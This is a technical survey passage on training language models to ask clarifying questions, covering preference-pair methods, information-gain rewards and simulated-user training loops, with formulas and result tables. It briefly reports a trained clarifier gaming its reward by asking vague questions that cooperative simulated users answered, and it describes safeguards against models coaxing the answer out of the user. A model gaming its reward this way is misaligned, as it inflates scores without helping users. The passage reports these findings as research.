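The experiments by Herlihy and colleagues show that GPT-4 seldom asked clarifying questions, but they don't establish why. A language model judged more than 23% of 600 real chatbot requests to be critically incomplete, and GPT-4 answered most of those directly. Simulated conversations about films ended in better recommendations when they opened with a few questions, especially if the request had revealed at most one of the user's constraints. But the researchers never varied the labelling, and they call their explanation a conjecture. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) offer another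 explanation in *Learning to Clarify*. They partly attribute the problem to the earlier stages of training, which teach a model to predict text rather than to choose between asking and answering.

### The loss for a pair of replies

Most of the methods in this section use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. For a request $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

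$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The first fraction is how many times more likely the preferred reply has become since then, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected reply. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between their logarithms into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change in the probabilities affects that number.

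Suppose training has raised the probability of the question about storage from 0.001 to 0.004 and lowered that of the in-memory code from 0.02 to 0.01. (Real replies are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is $0.1 \times (\log 4 - \log 0.5) \approx 0.21$, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.59. The model is still more likely to write the code than to ask. DPO rewards change relative to the starting model, so a model that almost never asks may have to change a lot before anyone notices a difference.

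Training also weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The weight is above 1/2 for a pair that has moved in the wrong direction and close to 0 for one that has moved a long way in the right direction.

If annotators prefer the in-memory code, the same loss makes the question less likely.

### Labelling a reply by what happens next

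Zhang, Knox and Choi keep the loss and change the labels. An annotator first answers each candidate question, then sees the model's final answer, and only then says which reply was best. They carried this out with simulated users:

1. Take a factual question for which people have recorded several right answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
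3. Have every simulated user reply to every clarifying question, and let the model answer each of them.
4. Score each of the seven candidates by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
5. Turn the ranking into pairs and train with DPO.

Applied to the login request, with one user who wants sessions in memory and one who wants a database, the scores would look like this. The last column subtracts an invented cost of 0.1 for the extra turn:

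| First reply | Memory user satisfied | Database user satisfied | Score | Score less cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code with sessions in memory | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Do sessions have to survive a restart?" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| "How long should the tokens be?" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The question about storage ranks first, the code based on a guess second, and the question about token length last. An annotator who sees only the first replies could easily rank the code above both questions.

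Apart from the rule for ties, Zhang and colleagues don't penalize the extra turn that a question takes, so a question that helps one user in a hundred still beats a direct answer. They also create one user per recorded answer, which gives a rare interpretation the same weight as a common one. Both choices push the model towards asking. A developer who knows how often each interpretation occurs could weight the users by that frequency.

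The researchers tested three small models on AmbigQA. The figures are F1 scores in percent, comparing the final answers with those the users expected:

| First reply and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, pairs ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
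| Always asks, pairs ranked by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, supervised only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, pairs ranked by the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows come close to testing the annotator explanation. Both use the same candidate questions, but one ranks them with Starling, a reward model built on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and the other ranks them by what they led to. Ranking by what the questions led to is better by 4 to 6 points. Starling's ranking was therefore a poor guide to which question helps. But Starling only compared questions with other questions, so we don't know whether it would also have ranked a guess above a good question.

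Asking for clarification improved answers even to questions with only one interpretation, raising Llama 3's F1 on them from 31.2 to 42.9. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still help rule out other answers. Real users who don't know the answer can't give such hints, so the gains may be smaller with them.

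The models that could choose whether to ask for clarification were not very good at choosing. Llama 2 asked for clarification on 56% of the questions, and its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model instead learned to ask when it can use the reply. The benefit was small, with an F1 of 24.3 against 23.4 for random choice.

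### ACT: contrasting asking with answering

Relabelling needs several recorded answers to each question. Chen and colleagues' method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), instead starts from conversations in which each turn has one right action, either to ask or to answer.

In one test example from PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial reports, a table gives a company's total liabilities as $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The user asks for the total liabilities without naming a year. The right action is to ask which year, so the preferred reply in a pair of this kind would be the question. The rejected reply does the opposite, and Google's Gemini Ultra wrote it for every training example. The model then improves on these pairs as it trains:

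1. It writes its own reply to the same turn.
2. A classifier decides whether the reply asks or answers. If that is the wrong action, the reply replaces the rejected one.
3. If the action is right, a simulated user and the model play the conversation through to an answer. A good answer makes the conversation the new preferred reply, and a bad one makes it the new rejected reply.
4. The model trains on the updated pair with the DPO loss.

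Step 3 means that a well-timed question can still lose, if the model goes on to misuse the reply.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on just 50 PACIFIC conversations. The first column of figures below rates the choice between asking and answering, with equal weight on each. The others rate the answers by word overlap. All are F1 scores in percent:

| Training | Choice of action | Answers at the end | Answers after a question |
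|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger model's reply preferred | 59.4 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| ACT with actions picked at random | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| ACT with the original pairs only | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT with fresh replies, no simulated conversations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The second row uses a common recipe that treats a stronger model's reply as better than a weaker model's. A pair of replies teaches a model when to ask a question only if asking is the difference between them. The pairs in this recipe may not differ in that way, and the model ended up worse than after supervised training. The earlier pharmacy comparison had a similar weakness, because its rejected replies were irrelevant remarks.

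ACT's advantage over supervised training shrinks with more data. After 250 conversations, ACT scored 89.6 for choosing the action and supervised training scored 86.9. When writing database queries in SQL, ACT got the right result 43.6% of the time with 50 conversations, and supervised training 21.9%. With 250, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%, and supervised training on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%. A developer with plenty of good conversations may not need ACT.

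Results were weaker on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. ACT's best score for choosing whether to ask or answer was 53.3. A model that never asked for clarification would score about 47 if 12% of the questions needed it, so ACT had learned little about when to ask. Chen and colleagues caution that their method treats every label as correct, although crowdsourced conversations are often noisy.

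### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by the conversation it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do without labels for when to ask. They score a reply by simulating what comes after it. If $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation so far, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the score is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

A language model plays the user to produce the continuations, which stop after a few turns to save compute. $R^*$ scores each complete conversation by adding a measure of the final result's quality to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracting up to one point for length. The length penalty covers what the user has to read and write, so needless questions and long wrong answers both lower the score.

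One test request was for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also lowercased the text and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked how the user wanted the text split. A language model that judged the helpfulness of each reply on its own preferred the finished code. Both replies scored zero on a measure of the immediate result, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher than the code when the rating was based on simulated continuations. This is only one example, but it shows the annotator problem with a language model as the annotator.

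A broader comparison supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained document-editing models using either immediate scores or scores that accounted for the next one to three turns. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher ratings for interactivity. Looking two turns ahead was the best compromise between quality and computing time.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and three tasks. All figures are percentages:

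| Version | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (tests passed) | Maths (correct) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the scores | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. In absolute terms, DPO on fresh pairs raised scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, and the model still failed most of the code and maths tasks.

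The model also asked for clarification more often on Abg-CoQA, a dataset it was not trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

The team then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% faster. People took longest with the third assistant, which was only prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

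The study used real people, so it provides stronger evidence than a simulation would. But everyone had to talk to the assistant for at least eight turns, so a question added little effort. People who expect a single answer might react differently.

### Learning from questions asked in meetings

Existing records of people at work can also supply preferred replies. Huang and colleagues took the turns in which somebody raised a question from transcripts of academic, industry and public-policy meetings, and used them to train GPT-4o with DPO. On their writing tasks, it scored 0.57, higher than both the untrained GPT-4o (0.51) and the supervised version. (Their best result came from reinforcement learning with a different base model, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

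Unlike the model that wrote the conversations for supervised training, the people in those meetings didn't know the answers to their own questions. That may be why the transcripts helped, but the two versions also differed in training method. A transcript also doesn't show which other replies would be worse, so the result depends partly on how the researchers chose the rejected replies.

### When the pairs go stale

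Stored preference pairs contain the mistakes that some model made before training. At first, the login model writes code that keeps sessions in memory, and a pair that contrasts this code with a question about storage can correct that. After some training, the model starts to ask questions, but perhaps about token length instead of storage. If no stored pair contains that mistake, the pairs don't correct it.

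Li and colleagues criticise preference methods, including ACT, for not adapting as the model changes. The criticism fits the relabelling method, which draws its candidate questions once, from the supervised model. It is less fair to ACT, which adds the current model's replies throughout training. Without those replies, ACT's score for choosing the action fell from 82.2 to 74.8.

In the CollabLLM experiments, fresh pairs added only 0.4 to 1.0 points on the three tasks. This may overstate their value, since the fresh-pair version started from the stored-pair version and trained further. Fresh pairs also take a lot of computation, because a simulated user has to take part at every step.

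### What a preference leaves out

A question that raises the share of satisfied users from 0.5 to 1.0 gets the same label as one that raises it only to 0.6. Li and colleagues object to relabelling for this reason too. Ranking candidate questions by information gain gives a better order, but DPO still uses only the order.

However, keeping the size of the score doesn't always help. CollabLLM's reinforcement learning, which used the scores themselves, beat DPO on documents and code but did worse on maths.

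Human annotators also judge small differences unreliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Doing the same with clarifying questions would remove many requests for which asking and guessing are about equally good, and those requests show a model where the boundary between guessing and asking lies.

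### Do people undervalue being asked?

Longer simulations don't solve the problem if people dislike questions that would help them. An annotator who finds questions tiresome may mark them down even after seeing the better result. But the annotator may be right. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that, for some users, a slightly better answer may not be worth the effort of replying. Their simulated users answered every question truthfully and never gave up, so their results can't show how often this is true.

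Participants in the CollabLLM study rated the conversation every three turns. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the two assistants that asked questions rose. People may therefore come to appreciate questions once they see how the questions improve the text, which an annotator judging a first reply cannot see.

A developer could measure this by having the same people label the same pair twice, once after seeing only the first replies and again after finishing both conversations. If many people switch from preferring the reply that guesses to preferring the one that asks, single-reply labels undervalue asking. If people still prefer the guess, the question probably wasn't worth the interruption, and the model should learn not to ask it.

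## Rewarding information gain

Several research groups have tried to calculate how useful a question is, so that training can use a score as well as a ranking of questions. Most measure how much the user's reply reduces the model's uncertainty.

### Information gain and value of information

Let $Z$ be what the user wants, $x$ the request and any conversation so far, and $A$ the user's reply to a question $Q$. Entropy measures the uncertainty about $Z$ in bits:

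$$H(Z \mid x) = -\sum_z P(z \mid x)\,\log_2 P(z \mid x).$$

It is 0 when only one possibility remains and 2 when four are equally likely. Expected information gain is the average drop in entropy after the reply:

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(Z \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(Z \mid x, Q, A)\big].$$

Suppose the login request came from one of four people, all equally likely:

| Person | Computer | Where sessions should go |
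|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mac | Database |
| 2 | Mac | Memory |
| 3 | Linux | Memory |
| 4 | Linux | Memory |

If the model asks which computer the user has, two of the four people remain whatever the reply, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. If it asks whether sessions have to survive a restart, one person remains a quarter of the time and three remain otherwise. Three equally likely people have an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the gain is $2 - 0.75 \times 1.585 \approx 0.81$ bits.

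Information gain therefore ranks the question about the computer first. But the same Python code runs on both machines, so the reply would not change what the model writes. Value of information takes this into account. If $U(y, z)$ is how good a result $y$ is for a person who wants $z$, then

$$\text{VOI}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y, Z) \mid x, Q, A\big]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y, Z) \mid x\big].$$

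The formula compares the best result the model can expect to produce after the reply with the best it can expect now. Score a program 1 if it keeps sessions where the user wants them and 0 otherwise. Without asking, the model does best to use memory, which scores 0.75 on average. After the restart question it can always score 1, so that question has a value of 0.25. The question about the computer leaves the score at 0.75 and has no value. (The condition for asking given early on, $s - k > q$, means that the value of information, $s - q$, has to exceed the cost $k$.)

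Value of information is closer to what a developer wants, but it takes a lot of work to compute. The model has to find the best result for every possible reply and somebody has to score those results, whereas information gain needs only probabilities.

One compromise is to measure uncertainty about the right result rather than about the person. The example has only two possible right results, code with a database (probability 0.25) and code with memory (0.75). The question about the computer doesn't change these probabilities, so it gains no information, while the restart question still gains 0.81 bits. But this measure also ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do, so the restart question gains 0.81 bits whether a wrong guess would waste a minute or log out every customer of a bank.

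### Early uses

Both measures are older than the current methods, and Li and colleagues cite an earlier use of each. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) ranked clarifying questions by their expected value of perfect information, meaning the value a question would have if its answer were completely reliable. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used expected information gain to choose the preferred question in each preference pair.

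Li and colleagues point out that this kind of work addresses what to ask and assumes that the model will ask something. Training on pairs ranked by information gain can also teach a model to favor the wrong question. For the four people above, the ranking would place the question about the computer above the one about restarts.

### How GRPO uses scores

Most of the newer methods rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same request. The model makes $G$ attempts, each attempt $i$ gets a score $r_i$, and its advantage is

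$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose five attempts score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation 0.34, so the two good attempts have an advantage of about 1.2 and the other three about −0.8. Training makes the tokens of the good attempts more likely and those of the others less likely, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right].$$

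Here $|o_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of its token $t$'s current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy.

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, because their advantages are all zero. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 31% of groups on a collaborative programming test and 76% on a customer-service test with long conversations.

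GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model asks the right question about a financial table and then copies the wrong figure, training discourages the question along with the mistake. A separate score for each question can help in both situations.

### Uncertainty over a list of attributes

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, trained a model called Nous to question people about a scientific diagram they wanted. They described diagrams with a fixed list of attributes, such as the layout, the colours and the number of components. From 1,000 real diagrams they counted how often each value occurs, and they used these frequencies as the model's starting beliefs. A reply that settles an attribute removes all the uncertainty about it, so the reward is the total entropy of the attributes that the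 reply settles:

$$r_t = \sum_{i\ \text{settled by the reply}} H(V_i).$$

For example, if four layouts were equally common, a reply that settled the layout would earn 2 bits. If nine in ten diagrams had a white background, settling the background would earn only 0.47 bits.

This simple sum treats the attributes as independent. If circular layouts nearly always came with curved arrows, choosing a circular layout would largely settle the choice of arrows, but a question about arrows would still earn full credit. Sun and colleagues also leave the attributes unweighted, arguing that entropy automatically favours the ones that vary most. But an attribute can vary a lot without mattering much. For example, colour schemes may vary more than any other attribute across diagrams, even though many users would accept any of them.

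To make training data, the researchers had several models propose questions, let a simulated user answer from the real specification, and scored each reply. They then trained versions of Qwen3-8B in four ways. The last column gives the share of pairwise comparisons that each version's diagrams won with human judges, using one of two image generators:

| Training | Turns | Total gain (bits) | Training time (hours) | Comparisons won |
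|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised, best question only | 17.1 | 94.3 | 13 | 49% |
| DPO, best against worst question | 21.5 | 111.3 | 15 | 59% |
| GRPO on stored questions | 20.3 | 120.5 | 28.5 | 68% |
| GRPO on fresh questions | 22.0 | 115.8 | 93 | 69% |

Training on every question in a group, with its score, worked better than training on only the best and worst questions, although the versions also differed in their loss and training time. The supervised version gained the most in the first five turns, 78 bits compared with 67 for GRPO on stored questions, but it gained only 16 more before it stopped.

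Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler reward that gave one point for each attribute settled. The model trained on it finished in 13.6 turns with a total gain of 97 bits, and its diagrams won 28% of the comparisons. The researchers blame broad, low-impact questions, which seem to explain about half of the gap in information gain between this model and the entropy-trained one. The entropy-trained model had gained roughly 110 bits by the same point in the conversation, so about half of the gap came from the simpler model stopping early.

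The entropy reward does not penalize asking questions, which may be why Nous asks so many. Ten people who tried it averaged 17 turns when they started from scratch and about 8 when they started with a draft.

### CIGAsk: the same prediction with and without the reply

CIGAsk needs no list of attributes. Li and colleagues use the correct answer $y^*$ that comes with each training question, and measure how much the user's reply helps a model predict it. They call this counterfactual information gain:

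$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t).$$

The history $h_{\le t}$ contains everything up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_{\le t} \setminus u_t$ is the same history without the reply. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen model. The question stays in both histories because a question such as "Do you mean 2019?" could make the 2019 figure more likely even before the user replies.

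Take the question about a company's operating loss carryforward, where the user means the figure for 2019, which is 73,260. Suppose the frozen model gives this answer a probability of 0.10 without the reply and 0.60 once the user has named the year. Then

$$\text{IG}_t = \ln 0.60 - \ln 0.10 = \ln 6 \approx 1.79 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3, so the reward for this question is 0.54, compared with 1 for a perfect final answer.

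When a model that was only prompted to ask questions got the same request, it asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated that the request was about the operating loss carryforward, and the model answered 131,028. That kind of reply barely changes the probability of the right answer, so the question receives almost no reward.

This score measures the gain from a single reply, and its average over possible replies equals the expected information gain. In the login example, a reply from a user who needs a database raises the probability of the right program from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. A reply from a user who doesn't need one raises it from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. Since the second kind of user is three times as common, the average is 0.81 bits, as before.

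Before applying the weight, CIGAsk limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats. One question can therefore add at most 0.6 to the score if the exchange is helpful, or subtract at most 0.15 if it is misleading. The simulated user also follows a rule never to mention numbers from the table. Without this rule, a model could achieve a large gain by getting the user to recite the answer.

CIGAsk standardises the question scores separately from the final scores and adds the two advantages. The question scores affect only the point at which the model asked, so a later mistake no longer cancels all the credit for a good question. But because questions are compared within a group, one that doubles the probability of the right answer may still get a negative advantage if another multiplies it by six. The weight of 0.3 has no effect if the gains are the only scores being standardised together, because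 dividing by their standard deviation cancels any constant weight.

### What the gain adds, and why the scorer stays frozen

Li and colleagues trained further 7-billion-parameter versions on the financial questions to see what the gain contributes. The first two columns of figures give F1 scores for the answers:

| Version | All answers | Answers after a question | Asked when ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
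| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% |
| Gain scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% |

Without the information-gain reward, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.744. In versions that lacked CIGAsk's separate bonus for asking at the right time, adding the information-gain reward had a similar effect, raising F1 from 0.683 to 0.736. The 3-billion-parameter model depended on this reward much more. Without it, the model asked questions roughly as often, but its score after a question fell almost to zero. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for part of a difference of 0.05.

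More surprisingly, the last row shows that a model that scored its own questions during training did worse than one with no information-gain reward at all. Li and colleagues explain that the score then shifts as the model changes. Suppose training lowers the probability of the right answer without the reply from 0.10 to 0.05. The reward for the same exchange would rise from 1.79 to 2.48 nats (before the limit), though the exchange is no more useful. *TIPS*, a method for training models that search for information, also uses a separate model as the scorer. It rewards each step by how much the step raises the probability that a teacher model assigns to the correct answer.

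The gain also depends on which model simulates the user. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in this role with two smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B worked nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.783, but with Qwen2.5-3B the F1 fell to 0.677. In a manual check of eight ambiguous cases, the 3B model's reply matched the user's intent only once. When it was asked "Which period?" and the user meant the first to the second quarter, it answered with the fiscal year 2019. A wrong reply like this can give a good question a low score.

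### Scoring the user's whole goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for customer service. They trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to help an agent that carries out tasks for simulated customers. After each action by the agent, the clarifier either asks the customer something or stays silent. Its reward is a belief update. If $G^*$ is a written description of what the customer wants and $L$ is its length in tokens, then

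$$R_t = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\log P_\theta(G^* \mid x_t, Q_t, A_t) - \log P_\theta(G^* \mid x_t)\Big).$$

One customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and settle the difference with a particular gift card. When the clarifier asked her to confirm the exchange, she repeated what she had already said. The average log-probability of the tokens in the description of her goal fell from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. When the clarifier asked how she wanted to pay, she gave the number of the gift card. The average rose from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, which means the typical token in the description became nearly twice as likely.

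Silence always earns 0, so a pointless confirmation can score worse than saying nothing. This gives the clarifier some incentive to stay silent even without a separate bonus for timing.

However, scoring the whole goal brings back the problem with the Mac and Linux users. A reply earns credit for any detail in the description, whether or not it affects what the agent should do. Averaging over tokens may also favor long details over important ones. A card number takes up more of the description than a short condition such as "only if it's free", so finding out the number could earn more credit even if the condition determines what the agent should do.

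The reward was also easy to exploit at first. The simulated customers were so cooperative that they revealed the next part of the goal when asked a vague question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the clarifier soon asked little else. Deng and colleagues fixed this with stricter customers, who answer vague questions with "No, that's all."

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the trained clarifier raised the success rate from 15.4% to 17.8% and asked 1.3 questions per task. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The test had 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, so for the Qwen3-8B agent the improvement was about two tasks in each. This agent also had little room to improve, because it succeeded only 18% of the time even when customers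 stated everything at the start. Most of its failures therefore had a cause other than missing information.

When Deng and colleagues dropped the second term and scored the clarifier only on $\log P_\theta(G^* \mid x_t, Q_t, A_t)$, the success rate fell to 12.8%. They conclude that the comparison with the earlier belief is essential, but the two rewards should produce identical advantages. All the candidate questions in a group follow the same conversation $x_t$, so the second term is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The drop may come from how the altered version scored silence, or from chance.

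Unlike CIGAsk, this method uses the model in training as the scorer, but Deng and colleagues saw no collapse. During training, the probability of the goal without a question fluctuated without a steady drift, while the probability after the reply rose. The method may have avoided collapse because the clarifier writes only questions. CIGAsk also trains a model to write the answers, which could change its predictions of those answers more.

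A frozen scorer is the safer choice on this evidence, but the case against self-scoring rests mainly on one training run. A developer who wants to score with the current model could set aside a few hundred finished conversations and rescore them regularly. If the scores for the same conversations keep rising, the reward is drifting.

### IGPO: progress toward the answer

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) is a related method for agents that look things up instead of asking a user. Wang et al. (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, reward each turn by how much it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer:

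$$r_t = P_\theta(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - P_\theta(y^* \mid h_{\le t-1}).$$

CIGAsk removes only the reply from the history. IGPO instead compares the end of one turn with the end of the next, so it can also reward the model's own reasoning during the turn.

Using a difference in probability instead of a difference in log probability also changes how much reward each turn receives. Under this formula, a rise from 0.10 to 0.60 receives 0.50 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.06 receives 0.05, although both are gains of 1.79 nats. A first question that narrows a hundred possibilities to about seventeen would receive very little reward, and the last question would receive most of it.

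*A²TGPO (2026)* refines the use of such gains. It compares the gain from a turn only with gains from the same turn in other attempts, so a third search is compared only with other third searches. It also lets informative turns change the model more in a single update. It did better than general and specialised methods on seven sets of questions, but all of them tested searching, where repeated queries don't tire a user as repeated questions can.

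### InfoPO: did the reply change what the model did?

Kong and colleagues calculate the gain without a correct answer. Their method, InfoPO, looks at the model's next action $a_{t+1}$, such as a line of code or another question, and measures how much the feedback $o_t$ contributed to it:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, o_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, \varnothing)\Big).$$

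$L$ is the length of the action in tokens, and $\varnothing$ is the sentence "No information found", which replaces the feedback. If a user answers the model's question by saying that sessions must survive a restart, and the model then sets up a database, the answer has probably made that code much more likely, so the question earns a reward. The question earns almost nothing if the model would have written the same code anyway.

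Kong and colleagues prove that, on average, this reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which is the information gain about the action. They also prove that a model can't succeed without enough of it. To pick the right one of $M$ equally likely intents with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the total expected gain has to be at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M - 1),$$

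where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. For four intents and 95% accuracy, the minimum is about 1.13 nats, or 1.63 bits. A yes/no question brings at most 1 bit, so the model needs at least two of them. The theorem works in only one direction, however. A model can collect 1.63 bits and still fail if they are about the wrong things.

The reward measures how much a user's reply influences the model's output, whether the influence is good or bad. If the user mentions Linux and the model adds a comment about Linux to otherwise identical code, the question that prompted the reply earns some reward. A question can earn a large reward if the reply sends the model in the wrong direction.

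InfoPO therefore adds a score for the final outcome. The weight on information gain is largest when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome, and shrinks as their outcomes spread out. On the collaborative programming test, where a simulated user knows the requirements and hidden tests check the code, the results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---:|
| None | 24.2% |
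| Information gain only | 28.5% |
| Best of three other reinforcement learning methods | 45.7% |
| InfoPO, information gain and outcome | 53.4% |

Information gain by itself improved the code only slightly. Its main contribution was to make outcome-based training work better.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the model was exploiting the reward by asking vague questions, as Deng and colleagues' clarifier had done. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information gain, 59% were questions about a specific missing detail and 12% were general open questions. When the researchers kept the weight on information gain fixed, general questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

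### What someone has to know in advance

The methods differ most in what they need before training can begin:

| Method | What the gain is about | Who scores it | What has to be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A list of attributes | A program, using frequencies | The list, its frequencies and the true values |
| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | The correct answer | A frozen model | The answer |
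| Deng and colleagues | A description of the user's goal | The model in training | The goal |
| IGPO (Wang et al.) | The correct answer | The model in training | The answer |
| InfoPO (Kong and colleagues) | The model's next action | The model in training | Nothing for the gain, but a way to score the outcome |

Real requests rarely come with a known correct answer. A user who asks for a login feature, for example, doesn't already have the correct program, or they wouldn't need a model. InfoPO only partly avoids this problem, because it performs poorly without an outcome score. Records of past conversations can supply the targets instead, as in the pharmacy system that Wei and colleagues built.

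Having one correct answer to compare against isn't always enough to measure information gain either. The likelihood of "73,260" is a good test of whether a model knows which year the user meant. But a login system can be written correctly in thousands of ways, and most of the tokens in any one of them would be the same with or without a database. A reply that settles whether to use a database might therefore barely change the average likelihood of a particular reference program.

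For code, tests can replace the reference program. A developer could have a fixed model write ten programs without the user's reply and ten with it, then count how many in each set keep sessions after a restart. If three pass without the reply and nine pass with it, the reply raised the success rate by 0.6. This increase estimates the value of the information in the reply, but scoring one question this way requires generating twenty programs.

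## Rewarding the recovery of hidden details with simulated users

Developers who remove details from a complete request know what the final result should contain, so they can score a conversation by checking how many of the removed details appear in the result. This requires one result per conversation instead of twenty, and no reference program.

Training can take tens of thousands of conversations, too many for people to take part in, so researchers have a simulated user answer the model's questions. The simulated user is a language model that has the complete request.

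### The training loop

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the image-generation study that also supplied the method of weighted redaction, uses a simple version of the loop:

1. A program picks an incomplete request with $k$ hidden details.
2. The model asks a question and the simulated user answers it. They do this $k$ times.
3. The model writes a full description of the image from the request and the answers.
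4. A judge, which is another language model, reads only that description and checks it for each hidden detail, for example whether a road sign is weathered.
5. The share of hidden details that pass is the reward.
6. The model goes through the whole conversation 32 times for the same request. As in GRPO, training favours the conversations that score above the group's average.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on 290 requests, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as both the simulated user and the judge. Two training runs used about 150,000 conversations.

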